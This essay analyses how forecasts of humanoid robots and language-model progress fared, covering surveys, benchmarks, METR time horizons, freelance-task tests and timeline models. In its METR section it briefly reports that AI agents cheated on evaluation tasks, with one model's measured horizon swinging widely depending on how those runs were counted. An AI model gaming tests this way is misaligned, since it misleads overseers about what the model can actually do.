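Richard van Hooijdonk reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts robots in the same 10% of households, or roughly 15 million robots, but in 2035. The later date halves the number of robots needed each year to about 1.7 million. Supplying that many is ambitious but no longer absurd. The forecast still assumes that the robots will be capable and safe enough for people to want one at home.

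The Norwegian company 1X began selling a home robot before it could do most housework on its own. In March 2025 its head, Bernt Børnich, said that robots able to do housework were still several years from sale, according to heise's *1X wants to test humanoid robots in private households before 2025* (2025). Seven months later 1X opened orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO. A person wearing a virtual reality headset then controlled it for most tasks, and the company planned an app for booking sessions with a remote operator, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Børnich may have been right about capability, but a forecaster who read his statement as a prediction about sales would have been wrong by years.

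### Funding rose without customers

In 2024 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the prediction as a miss, because investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025.

The report was wrong to infer from the lack of customers that investors would leave, but the reason it gave for its forecast was sound. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal, in a story that Brooks quotes, found founders of humanoid companies trying to calm expectations. The chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Another founder compared today's machines to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

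Investors were paying for a chance at a very large future market. Fortune (2025) reported that Figure, an American humanoid company, was discussing a funding round that would value it at nearly $40 billion. Ignoring the wait, an investor who saw a 4% chance of Figure becoming worth $1 trillion could consider that price fair without talking to any customers. Some of the support for humanoids had even less to do with sales. According to Fortune (2025), China gave incentives for making components and adopting robots, and told its industry to have a humanoid "ecosystem" by 2025. The article also cites a McKinsey count of about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million.

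A better forecast of funding would have accounted for events that could change investors' minds within a year, such as a fall in technology shares or the failure of a leading company.

### Robots that do one job

Other robots have spread widely. Factories install more than half a million industrial robots a year, about six times the number of humanoids that Bank of America expected for 2026. A typical one is an arm that welds or lifts the same kind of part thousands of times. Because its job is so narrow, it avoids most of the problems on Brooks's list. It stands on a fixed base, so it can't fall over. It draws power from the wall, and a fence keeps people out of its reach.

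Wheeled warehouse robots already move among people, but unlike humanoids, they stay upright when the power goes off. In his talk to the AI conference, Brooks attributed their success to abilities that had already matured. He said path planning was solved 20 years ago, avoiding moving obstacles became reliable over the past ten years, and building maps from camera images became reliable over the past three. Robots have also succeeded in the home. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, has sold tens of millions of robots, mostly vacuum cleaners that only clean floors.

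Between 2012 and 2018, Brooks's company Rethink Robotics supplied factories with thousands of robots that had a humanoid upper body and no legs. One of them, in Oregon, ran for 35,236 hours before its owner shut it down in late 2025. Rethink closed in 2018, so building a robot that can work for years in a factory doesn't guarantee a viable business.

### The dispute over hands

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He thinks developers are collecting the wrong data and training their robots to learn the wrong thing. Much of that data records how people move, but in his view handling objects depends on which forces to apply and when, and the motions follow from the forces. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. He also argues from experience that a robot technology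 needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each additional nine.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the dispute because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. He also forecast that a driverless taxi service would reach a major city about eight years later than one did.

The developers' best reply is that a robot can be worth paying for long before its hands match a human's. Many factory jobs consist of picking up parts and putting them in the right place. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that Figure's robots worked more than 1,250 hours at BMW and helped produce 30,000 cars, and it lists large companies as customers of Agility's robot, Digit. 1X has a deal to supply up to 10,000 humanoids by 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, mainly for plants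 and warehouses (Briefs). Developers can also collect better data than videos provide. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, and robots can record the forces they apply as they practice.

Even so, this is early evidence. The 1,250 hours equal about seven months of one worker's shifts, and less than 4% of the hours the Rethink robot in Oregon worked. They average two and a half minutes per car, which suggests that the robots repeated a single step, and an ordinary industrial arm can often do such a step. The record shows that humanoids can do factory work for months at a time. Buyers would have reason to prefer a humanoid to an arm if it could move between many tasks without reprogramming, but Tesla's factory robots could not do that in September.

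Wang Xingxing, head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has proposed a test of that ability. At a Beijing conference in August 2026, he said that humanoids were nearing their "ChatGPT moment", which he defined as succeeding at about 80% of tasks in unfamiliar places (Jungco (2026), in *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment'*). In a headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page the day after Jungco's article, the head of a robot company put that moment years away. Wang's definition makes his claim checkable, but 80% is a low bar for a product. A robot that does ten chores a day would get two wrong each day at 80%, but only one wrong in about 100 days at Brooks's 99.9%.

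The meaning of "humanoid" may also change. Brooks expects companies to replace legs with wheels, and many five-fingered hands with two-fingered grippers or suction cups, but still call the robots humanoids. Anyone who forecasts a million humanoids at work by 2035 should say whether these robots count, and whether they still count when a remote operator is moving their arms.

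## Forecasts about language models missed in both directions

Language models need no factories or city permits, so the delays that ruined forecasts about robotaxis and humanoids should matter less. Forecasts about language models still missed badly, but often because AI moved faster than expected. Executives' predictions of how much work the models would take over were too early or too vague, while forecasters were far too cautious about mathematical results and revenue.

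### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its eleven questions covered test scores, risk ratings, revenue and public opinion at the end of 2025, so the same people forecast several variables for the same date. AI Digest promoted the survey on X and through its newsletter, and 421 people took part.

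Epoch AI, which analysed the results, calls the respondents fairly junior. About 73% had professional or academic experience of AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Few groups expect more from AI, so if enthusiasm distorts forecasts, theirs should have been too high.

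| Question | Variable | Figure at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | Capability | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | Capability | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | Capability | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | Capability | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
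| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems with checkable answers | Capability | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Adoption (paid use) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | Impact | Under 0.5% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. The median for Cybench missed by the most of the five, at 20 points too low. Part of that miss came from the survey, because AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Epoch AI adds that some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

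The accurate 40% forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combines two groups that missed in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model it said had scored about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

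Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking and 65% for acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median was 30% for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. (In a separate study, biology experts also underestimated how much AI would help novices.) The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that rating when it revised its scale in April 2025. Because of the same revision, AI Digest announced that it would not be able to settle the weapons question, although the final scoring counted it as a yes. A question that depends on a company's own rating can become impossible to settle if the company changes the scale before the resolution date.

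The AI Futures Project, which worked on the survey with AI Digest, observed in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that accurate benchmark forecasts from people who expect human-level AI by 2030 would "naively" put that date on track. The scores don't support this, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions, and the difference was well within chance. People can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about how well those scores predict the ability to do a job, and a one-year survey can't distinguish between these views.

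### Why the revenue forecast was half the outcome

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. AI Digest's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date when people saw it, because the largest part, OpenAI's $3.6 billion, dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the December total at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic.

The stale baseline accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. A forecast of $16 billion from a base of $4.7 billion implies growth of 3.4 times in a year, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The rest of the miss is an error about growth, because revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

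Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with the lower figure for the whole year, but that probably mattered less. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and two the full year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she misread the question in this way. But she got her $17 billion forecast by multiplying the baseline in the survey, so the misreading did not change it.

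Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Many gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. One likely reason is that test scores come out with every new model, while only a few revenue figures had been leaked or announced. The background notes also mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which may have made $16 billion for three companies seem high.

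### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the people who use it. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and the organisers can't resolve most of the questions until the year ends.

Cotra's own forecasts for the same date were a METR time horizon of 24 hours, public concern of 2% and combined annualised revenue of $110 billion, with an 80% chance that revenue would exceed $60 billion. She also listed tasks that AI would probably still fail at by the end of 2026, including writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The forecast about papers has almost certainly failed, given the mathematical results below.

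Revenue may have exceeded the forecasts again. In February, analysts at SiliconANGLE (2026) projected that OpenAI would take in close to $40 billion during 2026 and Anthropic $15 billion to $20 billion. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. If OpenAI is only meeting the February projection, the two companies' combined annual rate was within a few billion dollars of Cotra's $110 billion before any growth in the fourth quarter.

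### Mathematics arrived years early

Underestimates of capability go back at least to 2022, when 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the AI questions were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

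| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One wave of progress in language models produced all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The same forecasters erred the other way on climate technology. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 30 to 60 times too high. Like carbon capture, robotaxis and humanoid robots need plants, energy and money, and forecasts overestimated their progress too.

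Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the formula.

In 2025 the institute put a harder question to a new panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel consists of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, whom the institute surveys every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. They were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved at the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027,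 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the 2030 figure at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

Two of the problems were solved within about a year of the paper's release. In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, and by his account Claude made an important suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a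 language in which a computer checks every step, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day.

The 20% may not be a simple error, because the question required more than a proof. Under LEAP's resolution criterion, the Clay institute has to report that someone has found a solution, and its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he put 2027 at only 2% because of the two-year rule. On his reading, a proof had to appear by the end of 2028 to count in 2030. If so, the experts gave a 20% chance that AI would help produce a proof within about three years. Two proofs arrived in little more than a year.

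The question could even resolve as "No" in 2030. Alpöge published code without a paper to explain it, so the two-year waiting period may not have started. The Poincaré conjecture is the only Millennium Prize problem solved earlier, and more than seven years passed between the publication of its proof and the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but also defends an "unhurried" evaluation and says mathematicians should understand the argument first. A reader who saw LEAP's "No" in January 2031 could conclude that AI had failed to solve a problem it solved in 2026. To avoid this, LEAP could have asked separately whether a proof passes a computer check and when Clay accepts it.

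The fine print doesn't account for all the low forecasts, because many of them rested on claims about capability. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could find new results only when they would be very easy for top mathematicians, and several panellists thought that language models would need an entirely new design. Those claims were wrong. Others dismissed a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Mayland took the remark seriously, gave 40% for 2030, and did better than the median. Hassabis was wrong about his own company, but about two months after his deadline, OpenAI solved the problem that reporters had linked to DeepMind's effort.

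### Two executives on agents and code

In a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as booking travel or fixing a program, without a person directing each step.

Altman's sentence forecast both deployment and impact. The deployment forecast came true that month, when OpenAI released an agent called Operator, though AI Digest was still describing such products as unreliable in the spring. Nobody can score the impact forecast, because Altman did not say which companies he meant or how large a material change would be, and he wrote "may", which no outcome can contradict. If he meant a large change across many companies, he was early. On 1 January 2026, Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money"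 year* quoted Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, saying that people would have assistants constantly working for them in the background "a year from now".

Altman could have made the forecast checkable by stating it in terms of adoption. For example, he could have written that by December 2025 at least one in ten large American companies would tell the Census Bureau that they used agents every week.

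Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific forecast on 10 March 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. This is a forecast of adoption because it concerns the share of coding that people hand to AI. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026, but he did not say whose code he meant.

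If Amodei meant everyone's code, his forecast for September was wrong. Alphabet told investors that autumn that AI was generating about half of Google's code, and few companies had better tools or more reason to use them. In October Amodei defended the forecast by saying it was true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Even that claim may have been too high, since in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at between 70% and 90%.

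Amodei's forecast was therefore roughly right for his own company and much too early for programmers in general. The people who use a new tool inside an AI laboratory are its most enthusiastic users, pay little for it and can ask its makers for help. Their experience is good evidence of the tool's capability but much weaker evidence of how soon a bank will change the way it writes software. The share of code AI writes is also a weak measure of how much work it has taken over, since programmers spend much of their time deciding what to build and reviewing other people's code.

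### Reading a plateau into disappointing products

Many sceptics made the opposite mistake in 2025. A lot of users found GPT-5 underwhelming when OpenAI released it in August, and within days the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. The same month, MIT's Project NANDA reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Commentators cited both GPT-5's reception and the report as signs that progress was running out.

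The reports of poor returns were at least partly right. The advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion in October and November 2025, and TechSpot reports that fewer than half of their current AI projects had paid off. But even if models are improving every month, a pilot project can fail because the company's data is disorganized, the staff ignore the tool or nobody has redesigned the work around it. The executives don't seem to have concluded that models had stopped improving, since 68% planned to spend more in 2026.

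GPT-5 is better evidence about capability than a failed pilot, but one release is a small sample, and users were comparing it with the expectations OpenAI had raised. Measurements over the following months did not show a plateau. The longest time horizon METR had measured roughly doubled between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and within 13 months of GPT-5's release AI had settled Navier–Stokes.

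It was also the second such alarm in a year. AI Digest created its survey partly because people were debating in late 2024 whether AI progress had stalled, and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open.

A real plateau is possible. In a plateau, several developers' new models would fail to improve, even at higher cost, on tasks where there is plenty of room to improve. A single benchmark levelling off is not enough evidence of one. Scores on SWE-bench Verified ended 2025 below the forecast, but Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a score of 81% was already close to the ceiling.

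### Impressive on one timeline, useful on another

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models become more impressive at the speed that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the speed that people with long timelines predict. People with short timelines expect human-level AI within a few years, while those with long timelines expect it to take decades.

The survey supports the part about impressive models, since a group with short timelines got the benchmarks about right. The part about usefulness fits executives' reports of poor returns and the low level of public concern, but not the companies' revenue. Epoch AI argues against Patel that this revenue grew faster than even people with short timelines had forecast. If revenue measures usefulness, AI became useful faster than either camp predicted.

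Patel's defenders could reply that revenue includes what customers pay for projects that fail. They could also argue that revenue is still small despite its growth. The $30.4 billion is about 0.3% of the more than $10 trillion that American employers pay each year in wages and salaries, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. A technology that could do most people's jobs would presumably earn far more.

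The low level of revenue is a fair objection, but it quickly matters less if the growth continues. Revenue that kept growing 4.8-fold each year would pass $10 trillion in under four years, and revenue that tripled each year would take a little over five. Growth will slow long before revenue reaches that level unless AI takes over a large share of paid work, and the two camps disagree about whether it will. One year of revenue therefore can't show which camp is right about the 2030s, but people with long timelines were wrong about 2025 if they expected sales to grow slowly.

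The reply about failed projects is easier to test, because a company that pays for a useless pilot usually cancels it when the budget comes up for renewal. If much of the 2025 revenue had come from such pilots, sales should have stalled in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than half of the three companies' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which suggests that most customers stayed and bought more.

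## Forecasting what AI systems can do

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters struggled to beat a formula that extended past trends, so a trend is a sensible place to start a capability forecast. Before extending a trend, a forecaster has to choose a measure, state the conditions under which the AI system will work, and set a success rate. After extending it, the forecaster has to estimate how much the measure differs from the work people want done, which is the hardest step and one that many forecasts leave out.

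### The measure and the conditions

A capability measure is useful for forecasting if it has several years of past results, room for scores to rise, and a unit that means something outside the test. Benchmark percentages often reach a ceiling, as SWE-bench Verified scores nearly did in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, avoids that problem, but as Fithian points out, its unit has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, an intuitive unit that readers can still easily misinterpret.

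Test conditions matter because the same model can do much better with different tools. METR tests each new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose its tools, then runs the full test with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. A cost limit is worth stating too, since a system that costs more than a person may never be used for the job. A forecast should also say whether it counts unreleased models. METR's chart covers only public models, and testing one takes at least a week or two, so the chart probably lags behind what developers are using internally.

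### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score, such as training a program to classify data. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. According to Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until this autumn, and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

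The AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR's staff check for runs in which it cheated. To summarize the results, METR fits this curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon, 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

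The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be large. The longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours in March 2026, but the longest 80% horizon in April was only 1.5 hours. A journalist could have correctly reported that AI could do 12-hour tasks or 90-minute tasks, depending on the success rate used.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours is much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. When METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

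### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles every d months, its value after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. From 10 hours, a year of growth gives 80 hours if d is 4 months, and about 33 hours if d is 7. After two years the figures are 640 hours and 108, so a modest disagreement about the doubling time becomes a sixfold disagreement about the result.

Errors in the starting value matter less. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the doubling time is four months, an error that large shifts a forecast date by about five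 months.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026, using a new suite with much longer tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information). If this is METR's usual 50% success figure, it fits the formula well, since the longest horizon a year earlier was about five hours and three doublings make 40 hours.

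In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the same method to forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that the slower long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised this in case the recent, faster growth continued. Within weeks a new model was measured at 12 hours. The November figure of 40 hours is about where Cotra had put the 80th percentile, so the method worked and the choice of doubling time caused the error. Extending the line from that figure to the end of 2027 gives about 490 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, 380 with 4 months and 145 with 7, and a forecaster should publish that whole range.

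These estimates are uncertain. METR warned that its previous suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called it "extremely noisy", as Understanding AI reported. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR declined to give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success (Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*). The November suite has more long tasks, but changing the suite also changes the quantity being measured, as METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) when it last did so.

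METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of a professional's work. The human task times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

### What 99% reliability is worth

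Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of succeeding is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 90% per step it is roughly 1 in 38,000.

Humans make plenty of mistakes in long projects but still finish many of them, because they notice the mistakes and fix them. People often use this arithmetic to argue that long tasks are out of reach for AI, but it leaves out this kind of recovery and would rule out long tasks for humans too. If an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps catches and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Software suits this kind of recovery because a failed test reveals the error and the agent can try again.

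An agent can't recover from an error that it doesn't notice or can't undo. If it misunderstands the brief at step 3, it may carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. If it pays the wrong supplier, it may notice the mistake but be unable to get the money back.

Retrying the whole task has similar limits. If an agent had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed on the same third of the tasks near its horizon every time, so retrying would probably not raise its success rate on them much above two thirds. Retrying also requires someone to recognize which attempt worked.

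For a use where failures have serious consequences, the forecaster needs a time horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more very short tasks. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate. If a single model had horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, its curve would imply a 99% horizon of about 45 seconds. This extrapolates the curve a long way, and the real figure could be several times higher, but 45 seconds is still the right order of magnitude to keep in mind when a headline gives a horizon in days.

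### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance work that clients have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects across 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and web apps. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional labor worth over $140,000 (Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges compare each agent's finished work with what a paid professional produced (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). An agent's score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the judges rate its work as at least as good as the professional's.

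The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Six months later the top score was still under 5%, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that it had "barely moved". About eight months after the launch, the top score was 16% (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

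A low score on a test like this doesn't show how close the agents are to succeeding. An agent may get nine parts of an animation project right and still fail, so agents can improve for months before the score rises. The score also can't exceed 100%, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success than the percentage. Those odds rose from 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 7 to 10 in November 2026, doubling every 2.7 months on average. At that rate, the score would reach 80% around June 2027. This forecast is weak because the rise came in jumps and the remaining projects may need skills that agents lack.

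GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week on METR's clean tasks, but it scored only about 21% on the freelance projects in Anthropic's table, although the median project takes a person less than a day and a half. The projects differ from METR's tasks in subject as well as in how people judge them, so messiness may not explain the whole gap. But a forecaster who took "a week of human work" literally would have expected a much higher score.

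Even the freelance projects leave out parts of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, write that the tasks in this test and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could automate an entire profession. The agent starts with a clear brief and doesn't have to find the client, work out what the client really wants, or answer for the result months later. A client who hired Claude Fable 5.2 for all 240 projects would get about 141 results that fell short of professional work, and would have to check all 240 to find them.

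### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that uses METR's trend to forecast when AI will reach a series of milestones. The central one is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best humans at choosing research directions and interpreting experiments. Later milestones go up to artificial superintelligence, which at almost every mental task is further above the best humans than they are above the typical professional.

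The model extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon that its authors guess an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts for the growth of computing power and staff, which may slow, and for AI speeding up its own development. It allows later doublings of the horizon to come faster than earlier ones, and runs many simulations with different assumptions.

The previous model, which supported the same team's April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, put the automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The new model gave 2032. In the previous model, partly automated AI research sped up progress a great deal before full automation arrived, and most of the change came from reducing that speedup. New measurements of AI systems mattered less.

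The forecast dates then moved earlier. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Two of his reasons can be checked with the growth formula. He cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one. With a year counted as 2,000 hours and a starting horizon of 1.5 hours, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower requirement by another six.

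That requirement is a guess. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to anchor the model, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift" (how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers), and they prefer uplift.

In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the forecasters then concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The forecast date had moved years later and then back again in under a year. The two biggest moves came from new views of how much AI speeds up AI research, which is much harder to measure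 than a time horizon.

### Wave 8 of LEAP

The LEAP panel relies on people's judgment rather than a model. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats some of its questions months later to see whether the same people have changed their minds. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

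The median forecast for when an AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, which is 10 months at the fast rate and 17 at the slow one, so even the slow trend reaches eight hours in the autumn of 2027. All three groups' forecasts therefore implied a sharp slowdown. If the November horizon of 40 hours is a 50% figure, and the 80% horizon is still about an eighth of that, the best models already had an 80% horizon of around five hours.

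The panel's definition of AGI sets a high bar. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with 2050 as the median year if that happens. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out that condition. The unconditional median is about 2057, based on combining the two answers and drawing a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065.

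The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and the panel's unconditional median of about 2057 are roughly 30 years apart, but they are for different events. An AI that replaces a company's researchers could exist long before a reasonably priced commercial AI beats most lawyers and accountants at nearly everything they do on a computer.

### Objections to extending the trend

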